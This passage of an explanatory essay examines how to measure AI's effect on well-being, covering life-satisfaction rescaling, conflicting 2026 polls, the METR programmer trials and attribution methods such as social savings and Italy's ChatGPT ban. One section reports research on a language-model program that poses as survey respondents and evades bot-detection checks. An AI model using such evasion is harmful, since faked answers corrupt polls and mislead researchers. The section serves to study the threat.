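| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 3.26 (stretch) or 2.66 (shift) |

The reconstructed figures are more believable than the reported ones, which imply that the pandemic made people happier and the invasion made no difference. But the evidence differs in quality. Germans gave their remembered scores in 2022 and may have been repeating a settled opinion that 2020 was a bad year. French respondents, surveyed during the pandemic, gave both 2020 and the year before an average of 6.72, so the whole French fall comes from the 0.12 correction for memory. Most of the drop appeared in hindsight, when French respondents a year later remembered 2020 as a 5.96.

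People in Ukraine later rated their satisfaction in 2018 at an average of 6.56, although the average reported at the time was 4.66. Ordinary forgetfulness is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but people living through a war may idealise the years before it.

### How much depends on memory

To estimate the memory error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans for their ladder score, then asked them two weeks later where they had stood on the ladder the first time. The remembered scores were on average 0.12 lower than the original ones. Since standards can hardly change in two weeks, Prati and Senik treat this gap as memory error and assume that it is no larger after five years. They support the assumption with an experiment on income, which has an objective scale. When 557 people in Britain recalled their earlier incomes, the average error was about the same after two years as after one.

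That is a reasonable test of memory for income but a weaker one of memory for feelings, and it covers two years instead of five. People may also want to believe that they have made progress, a bias that could be small over two weeks but large over five years. The error also varies between countries. In South Africa, the same two-week test gave a gap of about 0.45, so Prati and Senik advise against using 0.12 outside the West.

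Any mistake is repeated nine times in the American series, once for each link between periods. Applying their formulas to the published averages gives:

| Assumed memory error | 2004–08 score if the scale stretched | 2004–08 score if it shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.12 (used by Prati and Senik) | 17.2 | 12.7 |
| 0.60 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Prati and Senik test errors of up to 0.60 and find that well-being still rises, but with an error of 0.60 the rise since 1959 is about 30% instead of 90% to 160%. With an error of 0.74, the correction disappears, leaving only the reported scores.

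Easterlin thought that people recall what they earned and how they lived, not how they felt, and then judge that life by their present aspirations. If so, a reconstructed series would follow GDP even if nobody had become happier, because the ratings would reflect past incomes. The results for Ukraine don't show whether he was right, since people who remembered peacetime life and judged it from the middle of a war would also rate it highly.

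Prati and Senik offer some evidence that their measure reflects more than faulty memory. In a British panel, changes in the corrected score correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with people's statements about whether they were more or less satisfied than a year ago, compared with 0.34 for changes in the reported score. This support is weaker than it looks because, in the shifting version, the corrected change is the current score minus the remembered one, with a fixed adjustment. The researchers were therefore comparing two ways of asking nearly the same question in the same interview.

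Their German results are more persuasive because they concern later behaviour. Changes in the corrected score predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than changes in the reported score did. The two were about equally good at predicting who would leave unemployment. In the year people had a child, reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points, but the corrected score rose by 0.05 to 0.20. New parents may be happier but have higher standards, or they may be reluctant to admit that life was better before.

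There is also direct evidence that people's standards change. When Prati and Senik asked Americans about the past five years, 42% thought their idea of the best possible life had risen, 20% thought it had fallen, and 38% thought it had stayed the same. But the question included an example of someone whose ideal income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000, which may have encouraged people to answer that their own ideal had risen.

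Prati and Senik say their data cannot separate rescaling from adaptation, and they don't believe American well-being more than doubled. The reported scores are right only if there was no rescaling, and the reconstructed ones only if there was no adaptation. They call both assumptions "implausibly extreme" and expect the truth to lie in between.

### Do life events still matter as much?

Harrison's test compares how much losing a job lowers people's satisfaction scores now with how much it used to, without relying on memory. Just as a table would measure fewer centimetres if each centimetre grew longer, the drop should be fewer steps than before if each step of the scale now covers more well-being, even if losing a job hurts just as much.

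Harrison used about 650,000 German observations from 1991 to 2022 to follow five events: unemployment, separation, a partner's death, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. The initial effect of unemployment shrank from about 0.6 points to 0.3, and the average effect across the five events fell by about 35%. If these events still matter as much to people as they did in the early 1990s, and the worst possible life has not changed, a recent score of 7.4 corresponds to 7.4/0.65, or about 11.4, on the scale people used then.

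A stretched scale should shrink every effect, but only three of the five shrank. The effect of separation stayed about the same, and the estimated effect of a partner's death grew slightly, although the data are consistent with anything from a 37% fall to a 72% rise. The events may instead have become easier to bear, for example because more people get counselling. Harrison finds rescaling more plausible but cannot rule out this alternative.

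Allowing the effects of events to vary with income did not remove the decline, which fits poorly with the usual account of rescaling, in which people become stricter because they are richer. If German standards did rise, something other than income may have raised them, such as comparisons on social media. Harrison also cites earlier work by Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger, who found that life circumstances had similar effects on satisfaction and on everyday feelings. They took this as a sign of little rescaling, because rescaling should distort only satisfaction.

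### What AI could do to the scale

AI could change people's standards before it changes their lives. The person with 50 units of well-being out of an imaginable 80 scores 6.25. If news about AI and medicine raises the best life they can imagine to 88, their score falls to 5.68, although nothing else has happened to them. That drop of 0.57 is more than twice the smallest change that a survey of 1,000 people a year can detect. If AI then raises their well-being by 10%, to 55 units, their score returns to 6.25 and the survey shows no effect.

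Fear could have the opposite effect. If people start to imagine an AI catastrophe, their idea of the worst possible life gets worse, and their present life looks better by comparison. Lowering the bottom of the scale from 0 to −10 units would raise the original score to 10 × 60/90, or 6.67.

Flat satisfaction scores are therefore weak evidence that AI has not helped people, and a fall does not necessarily mean it has harmed them. But rescaling does not justify assuming that lives have improved in ways the scores miss. Higher hopes might actually make people less content with what they have, in which case the drop to 5.68 would be a real loss.

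Giving AI to a random half of a group does not fully solve the problem, because using AI may change people's standards. Prati and Senik describe a study of people who applied to move to New Zealand through a lottery. The winners earned more and rated their position higher than before they moved, but they did not report greater well-being than the applicants who lost. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. People's standards have less time to change in an AI trial that lasts a few weeks than in one that lasts several years.

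To correct for rescaling later, survey organisations need to collect the right answers now. Prati and Senik recommend three questions:

1. How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?
2. How satisfied were you about one year ago?
3. How satisfied were you about two weeks ago?

The first question should open the survey, with the second straight after it, and both should be repeated at the same time each year. Comparing how people now remember last year with the answers they gave then shows how far their standards may have moved. The third question measures memory error. Prati and Senik think asking it once could be enough, but repeating it would show whether the error stays constant, the assumption their method most depends on.

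In 2009, Gallup dropped a World Poll question that asked people to rate their lives as they were five years earlier. It brought the question back in 2023. If Gallup keeps asking it, researchers can compare how people in 2028 remember their lives in 2023 with the ratings people gave at the time, soon after chatbots came into wide use.

Researchers could also ask survey respondents to rate the life of a fictional person, using the same description every time. If the ratings fell over the years, that would suggest stricter standards without relying on people's memories. Harrison reports that studies of this kind usually find modest rescaling, but warns that people may interpret the description differently as their own lives change. Few long-running surveys include such descriptions, and one that added them in 2030 could not show how standards had changed in the 2020s.

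## What people say when asked about AI's effect on their lives

Researchers can also ask people directly how AI has affected their lives, rather than asking about life satisfaction in general. Two surveys from 2026 got sharply conflicting answers. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) found that 79% of 1,025 Americans considered AI's overall influence on their lives positive, and about 4% considered it negative. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a telephone poll, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to make their daily lives worse on balance, and 34% expected it to make them better.

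Most national polls have results closer to Quinnipiac's. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The question about pace has little bearing on quality of life, since someone can be glad to have a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down.

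### Whose life, and when

Polls differ in whether they ask about the respondent's own life or society, and about the present or the future. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults what AI would do to society and to them personally over the next 20 years. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* covers AI's impact on society today, while Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers its impact on the United States over the next decade. In *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, Change Research asked voters whether AI had already changed their lives, and the 59% who said it had then judged the change.

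The answer options also affect the results. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, but Quinnipiac offered no middle answer. The last column of the table therefore counts only people who took a side.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Positive share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | Own life, so far | about 4% | 79% | 95% |
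| Change Research | Own life, so far (if changed) | 37% | 33% | 47% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Own life, next 20 years | 31% | 23% | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University | Own daily life, in future | 55% | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | United States, next decade | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Society, next 20 years | 40% | 16% | 29% |
| Ipsos | Society, today | 35% | 10% | 22% |

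Leaving MIT aside, people are clearly more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. They know their own lives firsthand and society largely through the news, so the gap may mean the news is too gloomy. But both judgements can also be correct. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of workers were concerned about losing their own. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, the 70% would be right, and so would most of the workers who weren't concerned.

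Fears about the future explain part of the negative answers. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. But people reported about the same current impact on their lives as before, and in 2026 nearly half said AI affected them only a little or not at all. So expectations probably worsened more than experience did. Quinnipiac also asked people how concerned they were about AI shortly before asking about harm, which may have made their answers more negative, much as Gallup's political questions lowered ladder scores.

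### Why MIT's result is so high

MIT's sample is a more likely explanation for its 79% than its question about people's own lives so far, because Change Research asked much the same thing and got slightly more negative answers than positive ones. Poonsiriwong, in *State of AI & Human Flourishing*, describes the MIT study as a pilot survey, and the summary of its results does not explain how the researchers found their participants.

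Quinnipiac's figures suggest that MIT's participants were not typical. Only 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI affected their daily lives at all, including 30% who said "only a little". If MIT's participants had been like them, practically everyone who noticed an effect would have had to call it positive. High incomes alone would not explain the difference. Among households with incomes above $200,000, 52% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, twice the share among those below $50,000 but still far below MIT's 79%.

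A sample made up mostly of AI users would give a result closer to that of MIT's survey, in which 64% reported a positive influence at work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots and that 30% of adults, or 61% of users, say chatbots help their productivity. But only 8% of adults, or 16% of users, said chatbots help their happiness, and nearly three-quarters of users said chatbots neither help nor hurt it. Many people who report a "positive influence" may therefore find AI useful without feeling any happier.

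### Regional differences

Americans are also more negative about AI than people in most other countries. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries in 2026, and positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta.

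Ipsos found a similar divide in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In an earlier Ipsos survey, described by the Economics Observatory, people in every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks. People in Singapore were also strongly optimistic, an exception among rich countries.

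Greater optimism about AI in poorer countries probably rests more on hope than on experience, since Microsoft estimates that a much smaller share of people in the Global South use generative AI. It therefore doesn't show that AI has done more for people there. Ipsos also interviews people online, and its samples in many poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the population. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), however, reports that respondents to a separate Pew survey of 37 countries were pessimistic about jobs and inequality.

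Pablo Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, told Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may react more negatively to AI, but that the data cannot show how much of their answer is about AI itself. Frequent users tended to trust AI more and worry less, although nobody knows whether use reduces worry or calmer people use AI more. Even so, 68% of daily users in the United States said they were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

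People can be worried and hopeful about AI at the same time. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. When interviewers asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose, and one woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with a yes-or-no question about each feeling.

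### A question few people can answer

To say whether AI has improved their life, a person has to know where it has affected them, imagine the same years without it, and compare the two. Each step is hard. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of Americans were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary in search results. Gallup's test participants usually took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out search tools and smart home devices. Effects that come through an employer's hiring decisions or the ranking of a news feed are even harder to notice. The surveys that offered people money to give up AI required a similar comparison, but only for one month.

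Eileen Yam, a survey researcher, told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when they have the option. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 19% were unsure how AI would affect them personally. There is rarely any way to check the answers everyone else gave.

One exception is a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) covers 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that 16 programmers did in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

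Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

These programmers were much better placed to judge AI's effect than someone answering a poll. They knew the work well, did similar tasks with and without AI, and recorded the times themselves, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study covered only 16 people in one kind of job (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they reported. They may have confused ease with speed, since waiting for a program to write code takes less effort than writing it. If so, AI could have made their work more pleasant while slowing it down, and they might have answered a question about enjoyment accurately.

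The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both estimates are compatible with a 9% slowdown.

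METR thinks its measurements understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and tools have improved a great deal since. Programmers who say today that AI saves them time are probably right, but they were just as confident in early 2025, so their confidence is poor evidence of how much time they save.

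### Programs that fill in surveys

Even if people could judge AI's effect perfectly, researchers would still need to know that the answers came from people. Many cheap surveys use opt-in panels, which anyone can join online, usually for a small payment. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys as an invented person with a particular age, education and politics. It also imitates human mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

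Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human participant might earn $1.50, so cheating could be profitable. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. Those races were close, and changing a lopsided result takes many more fakes. To turn a true figure of 60% into MIT's 79%, fakes would have to make up nearly half the sample, even if all of them were positive. Small changes in opinion are easier to fake. If fakes made up 5% of a sample and all gave a positive answer, a true 34% would become 37%, which could be mistaken for a real improvement.

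Westwood showed what a program can do but did not measure how often it happens. Milder forms of the problem are already common. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that about a third of participants on one online research platform had used AI to help write answers to open questions. This is a particular problem for surveys about AI, because people who use a chatbot to help write their answers are likely to be keen users.

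Opt-in panels were unreliable even before chatbots. Roser, who excluded them, cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. Pew and similar organisations invite people mostly by post at randomly chosen addresses, so a program cannot sign up many times. A real member can still paste the questions into a chatbot, but this affects only one set of answers. Quinnipiac's interviewers speak to people by phone, which makes automated answers even harder. Both methods cost more than opt-in panels, but chatbots have made opt-in panels worse value for money.

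### Worry as a cost

People's attitudes matter even where their estimates of AI's effects are wrong. On the preference account of well-being, what people want for their society counts as well as what they want for themselves. In Quinnipiac's survey, 5% of respondents thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, and 47% thought they did not. Someone can object to being unrepresented without knowing whether AI has saved them time.

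Worry about AI is one of AI's effects, and it makes people's lives worse even if what they fear never happens. A translator who spends two years expecting to lose their job to AI has had two worse years even if they keep it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in a year.

Roser cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This doesn't establish how much the concern lowers their quality of life, because someone can tell an interviewer they are concerned and not think about it again for months. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to measure how often people worry about AI and how much worse they feel when they do. They should not subtract the result from life satisfaction scores, because people who are miserable about AI have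 presumably already rated their lives lower.

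## Separating AI's effect from everything else that changed

People cannot reliably report how AI has changed their lives, so researchers have to compare outcomes to work out how much of an observed change AI caused. This is called attribution. The simplest approach is to compare before and after, as Frijters did when explaining his vote on the well-being panel. He told Barrington-Leigh and colleagues that well-being had declined since 2010 and AI came to fruition only after that, so "an initial guess is that AI has not helped".

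Frijters offered this only as a guess, and it is wrong if well-being would have fallen further without AI. Since 2010 there has also been a pandemic and a surge in prices. Mohsen Joshanloo, a psychologist at Keimyung University in South Korea, took neither side in the vote, partly because AI is so entangled with other technological, economic and social changes.

### Falling in the West, rising in most other places

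The decline that Frijters started from is not worldwide. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compared Gallup's ladder scores for 2006–2010 with those for 2023–2025. Of 136 countries, 79 had statistically significant gains and 41 had significant losses. Among Western industrial countries, 15 had significant losses and only four had gains. Scores rose most in Serbia, Bulgaria and Georgia, where the same before-and-after reasoning could lead someone to conclude that AI had made people much happier. However, negative feelings became more common in every region, which favours Frijters's argument.

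The contrast is sharpest among young people. Under-25s' scores fell by an average of 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but rose in 85 of the 136 countries. The table uses slightly different periods, 2006–2011 and 2020–2025.

| Under-25s | Change in ladder score | Felt sad the day before | Used social media in the past 30 days (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | −0.81 | 15%, then 25% | 96% |
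| Western Europe | −0.31 | 14%, then 17% | 96% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 19% both times | 90% |

Much of the decline in ladder scores is probably real. Rising standards could lower the scores without any change in people's lives, but reports of sadness also rose most where scores fell most, and those reports cover only the previous day, so they should depend less on people's standards.

Nearly all young people in these regions use social media, so use alone cannot explain why scores fell in one region and rose in another. Social media could still have done equal harm everywhere, but then something else must have raised young Latin Americans' scores by about 1.1 points relative to the scores of young people in the four English-speaking countries. Comparing regions can show how large the effect of other factors would have to be, but not what those factors are.

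### Are recommendation algorithms to blame?

Heavier use in some countries might account for part of the gap. Using a 2022 survey of 15-year-olds, Helliwell and colleagues measured how life satisfaction varied with time online in Britain and Ireland, then multiplied this by the extra hours American teenagers spent online. The extra hours explained only 8% of the additional American decline for girls and 5% for boys, though the chapter's chart implies about 22% for girls. The calculation assumes that an hour online does the same harm in both places. Nobody can check that with these data, because the American survey left out the question about life satisfaction.

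English-language content is not enough to explain the fall in young people's scores either, because the size of the fall varied among English-speaking countries. Scores fell by 0.98 in the United States and Canada, 0.65 in Australia and New Zealand, and 0.39 in Britain and Ireland, compared with 0.30 in the rest of Western Europe.

On social media, the relevant AI is the software that chooses what people see. In a Mexican survey of about 31,000 people, frequent users of WhatsApp and Facebook were more satisfied with their lives, while frequent users of X, Instagram and TikTok reported more negative feelings and more mental health problems. Helliwell and colleagues call WhatsApp and Facebook "social connection" platforms and the other three "algorithmic content" platforms. Across 17 Latin American countries, users of each type were more satisfied than non-users, but the link was weaker for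 the algorithmic platforms.

This is suggestive, but Facebook also uses algorithms to rank posts, so the two groups are not a clean comparison of feeds with and without AI. People also choose their platforms. Someone with many friends has more use for WhatsApp, and an unhappy person may spend longer scrolling through TikTok. Isolating the algorithm's effect would require comparing similar people on the same platform, with and without the algorithm.

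Helliwell and colleagues make no causal claims from the survey of teenagers. The summary published with the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* goes further, concluding that heavy social media use appears to be contributing to the fall in young people's well-being in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. It also draws on the other chapters, which include natural experiments and studies that follow people over time. Both positions can be right, since heavy use could harm many teenagers without explaining why scores fell so much further in Canada than in Ireland. Chatbots cannot have started the decline, because young people's scores in the four countries were already falling sharply between 2016 and 2019.

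### Why a powerful technology can look weak at first

Many economists consider AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The benefits of such technologies can take decades to appear. The standard example is the electric motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines its use in American factories. Manufacturers' total factor productivity, the ratio of their output to the labour and capital they used, grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

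Much of the delay came from existing buildings. Older factories ran their machines with shafts and belts driven by steam or water. Owners had little reason to scrap plants that still worked, so many added electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines. In the 1920s, companies built new factories with a separate motor for each machine. They could put everything on one floor in the order the work required, and change one department without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80% during the decade.

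An economist would have found little benefit from the electric motor in 1910 and could easily have given it too much credit in 1929, because the labour market had changed too. War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electricity and the new labour market both affected all of them. David and Wright attribute the surge to both. They also found that the productivity of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, which is better evidence for electricity's role than the timing.

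*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why official figures can make the delay look worse than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce output worth 100. For a year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity seems to drop by 10%, although the ten have built something valuable that the figures leave out. Later, the same 100 people produce 115. Productivity then seems to have risen more than it has, because part of the gain is a return on that uncounted year of work. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

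Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate this hidden investment. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as hidden assets. They estimate that, after correcting for computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. They found that the effects for AI were still small but growing. But share prices also rise when a company gains market power or investors are overly optimistic, so the method could overstate hidden investment during a stock market boom.

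The J-curve can also be used to explain away weak results, because a technology that will bring benefits in ten years can look the same today as one that never will. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival explanation that AI's promise is unfounded. Weak early results are therefore poor evidence against AI and no evidence for it. A better test would be to record how much firms spend on retraining and reorganisation, then see whether those that spent more do better later.

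These other investments also make it hard to divide up the credit. Early cars were slower and less reliable than horses and became widely useful only with roads, traffic laws, driver training and insurance, according to an IWB Blog summary of work by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon. Suppose that software for reading scans saves ten lives a year in a district with enough extra doctors to treat the patients it finds, and that neither the software nor the extra doctors would save anyone alone. Removing the software would lead to ten more deaths a year, and so would removing the extra doctors. Adding the two effects gives 20 lives, twice the number saved, so there is no correct percentage to assign to AI. We can still say how many more people would die without AI, but the number is ten a year in this district and zero in one without the extra doctors.

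### Growth accounting and Fogel's railways

Economists often measure a technology's contribution by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output into three parts:

output growth = capital's share of income × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth + growth in total factor productivity

Growth accounting can estimate AI's contribution by separating AI equipment from other capital. If that equipment earned 1% of national income and grew by 40% a year, it would contribute 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. But Leunig (2010) explains in *Social savings* that this method in effect assumes the resources used would otherwise have stood idle. If investors would have put the same money into equally profitable warehouses, the economy would have grown about as fast without AI, yet the method would still credit AI with 0.4 points. The growth left over after counting capital and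 labour doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because it includes better management and measurement errors along with any benefits of AI.

The economic historian Robert Fogel took the alternative as his starting point. In the early 1960s Fogel asked how much more it would have cost Americans to move the same goods between the same places without railways:

social saving = (cost without the technology − cost with it) × quantity used with it

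If a million people get something for $8 that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. The social saving can include benefits that GDP misses, such as time saved on leisure journeys.

Fogel pointed out that if railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic while adding very little to the economy. He was responding to historians who thought railways must have been vital because everyone used them. Similarly, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show that it beats the alternatives for many purposes, but we can't tell from that number how much better it is.

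Fogel concluded that railway freight had saved at most 4.7% of national output in 1890. The figure depends heavily on what Americans would have used instead. If they had only had wagons, the saving would have been more than a third of national income. Fogel assumed they would also have used canals, and drew on detailed maps to plan 5,000 miles of new ones that would have been worth building. The economic historian Albert Fishlow arrived at about twice Fogel's figure. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* reports that the economist Thomas Holmes questioned Fogel's reliance on the theory of competitive markets to predict how water transport would have developed without railways. Estimates of AI's effect also depend on what would have happened without it. If chatbots didn't exist, technology companies might have spent the money on better search engines, or they might have let search engines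 stagnate for lack of competition.

Social saving is an upper limit on the gain to people who use a technology directly, because it assumes they would do just as much without it. For chatbots, that limit can be far above the actual gain. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions a year at 10 cents each, and the alternative is an expert who charges $10 a question. The social saving is $9.90 × 1,000, or $9,900. But if this person would spend $100 a year on answers whatever the price, they would have asked the expert only ten questions. Their actual gain, the consumer surplus, is about $460, less than 5% of the social saving. The overstatement grows as the price falls further. Leunig calculates that for someone who spends a fixed amount, the gain is 69% of the social saving if the price halves and 26% if it falls to a tenth.

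Social saving also leaves out gains in other industries. The economist Paul David suggested that these gains might have made railways worth ten times the usual estimates, but he didn't name any such industry. Leunig thinks this is a very strong claim but offers the mail-order company Sears as an example. Sears could sell perhaps 40,000 products cheaply because trains delivered them quickly and reliably. A social saving can also be small because it was measured early. Steam engines saved Britain only about 0.2% of GDP in 1800, before anyone had built a steam railway.

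### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Researchers can also estimate what would have happened without AI from people it has affected less. They might compare towns that got a technology early with towns that got it late, or jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't:

estimated effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group

Subtracting the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed group removes anything that affected both equally, such as a national recession. This works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and if AI had no effect on the less exposed group. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. Software companies are among the heaviest users of AI, but a rise in interest rates could also reduce their hiring more than a hospital's. And if AI makes goods cheaper for everyone, both groups gain and the subtraction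 removes that benefit from the estimate.

Spillovers, a technology's effects on people outside the group that uses it, can hide a real gain. In this invented example, a health service uses AI to screen for tuberculosis in half of a region's villages. Doctors treat patients sooner, so those patients infect fewer people, including in neighbouring villages. Without the screening, a shortage of medicines would have raised the number of cases everywhere. The table gives new cases a year per 100,000 people.

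| | Before | After, without AI | After, with AI | True effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with screening | 200 | 220 | 150 | −70 |
| Neighbouring villages | 200 | 220 | 170 | −50 |

The researchers never see the third column. They see that cases fell by 50 per 100,000 people in the villages with screening and by 30 in the others, so they estimate the effect as −50 − (−30), or 20 fewer cases. If the two groups of villages are the same size, AI has prevented an average of 60 cases per 100,000 people across the region, three times the estimate. A before-and-after comparison would also be wrong, since it would show an average fall of 40.

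Spillovers can also make a technology look better than it is. Suppose two groups of applicants would normally split 20 vacancies equally. One group gets AI help with its applications and wins 15 of the jobs, leaving five for the other. Comparing the groups would suggest a gain of ten jobs, although the same number of people are in work.

In the tuberculosis example, researchers could use villages too far away to benefit from the screening as a comparison group. A similarly unaffected group is hard to find for chatbots, because people who never use one still read text written with AI, compete with colleagues who use it and buy from companies that rely on it.

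### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A sudden ban allows researchers to compare people with and without access to an AI tool when neither users nor companies chose who lost it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service stayed unavailable until late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 people who share code on GitHub. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it, stopping before Easter.

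In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced programmers there were about 10% more likely to produce something on GitHub on a given day, and the quality of their work also rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers' total output did not change systematically, but they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot.

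During the ban, Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's own AI coding assistant, and there are signs that many quickly began using software that hid their location. The study therefore measures the effect of making one AI product, the ChatGPT of early 2023, harder to reach. Public activity on GitHub is also only part of a programmer's work. Someone who lost access to ChatGPT might have asked other programmers on the site instead, which could look like higher output.

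Even a fully enforced ban would show only what people lose when AI suddenly disappears, so a short outage is better evidence about convenience than about quality of life. People who have reorganised their work around a tool may struggle for a week without it but manage well after a year, once they have recovered old skills or found substitutes. Four days is also too short for people to regain skills that AI had weakened or friendships it had displaced.

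### What randomised trials can and cannot settle

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets AI. Early adopters differ from everyone else, but with enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in income, skill and enthusiasm for technology. No other method of estimating an AI tool's effect on its users depends on so few assumptions.

Randomisation does not remove spillovers, though. If the health service had chosen which villages to screen at random, the researchers would still have found 20 fewer cases instead of 60. They could avoid this by randomising whole districts that are far apart, but such trials are much larger and more expensive. With the job applicants, spillovers could instead make the benefit look too large. A trial could correctly find that AI help gets its users more interviews, but giving the same help to every applicant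 in the country would not create more vacancies.

Slow effects are also hard to measure in a trial. An experiment with electric motors in 1900 would probably have placed them in factories designed for steam and missed the later gains from buildings designed for electricity. A trial of AI that lasts a few weeks can miss both the benefits of reorganising work and harms that build up slowly, such as lost skills. Running it for several years would help, but by then the AI tool being tested would be obsolete.

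### How much of the research measures anything

Few studies of AI and well-being have used any of these methods. Luna Carmeno and colleagues screened 6,655 records and kept 1,291 studies of AI's effects on people and the environment. Only about 215 (28%) of the 768 studies on well-being were quantitative. Conceptual studies made up 66% of those on health and 64% of those on social cohesion, so many of the positive conclusions about AI in medicine and the negative ones about its social effects are based on argument rather than measurement. The database searches ended in December 2024, so the review largely misses the past two years of research.

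Luna Carmeno and colleagues identify one study as the first empirical work on AI and subjective well-being. It covered 137 countries and found that those with more AI adoption had lower current and expected well-being. They think this is probably because AI makes people anxious about their jobs, incomes and privacy. That is plausible, but AI use is highest in rich countries, and many Western ones were becoming less happy before chatbots existed. Unless a study can separate AI's effect from whatever caused that earlier decline, it has the same weakness as Frijters's guess.

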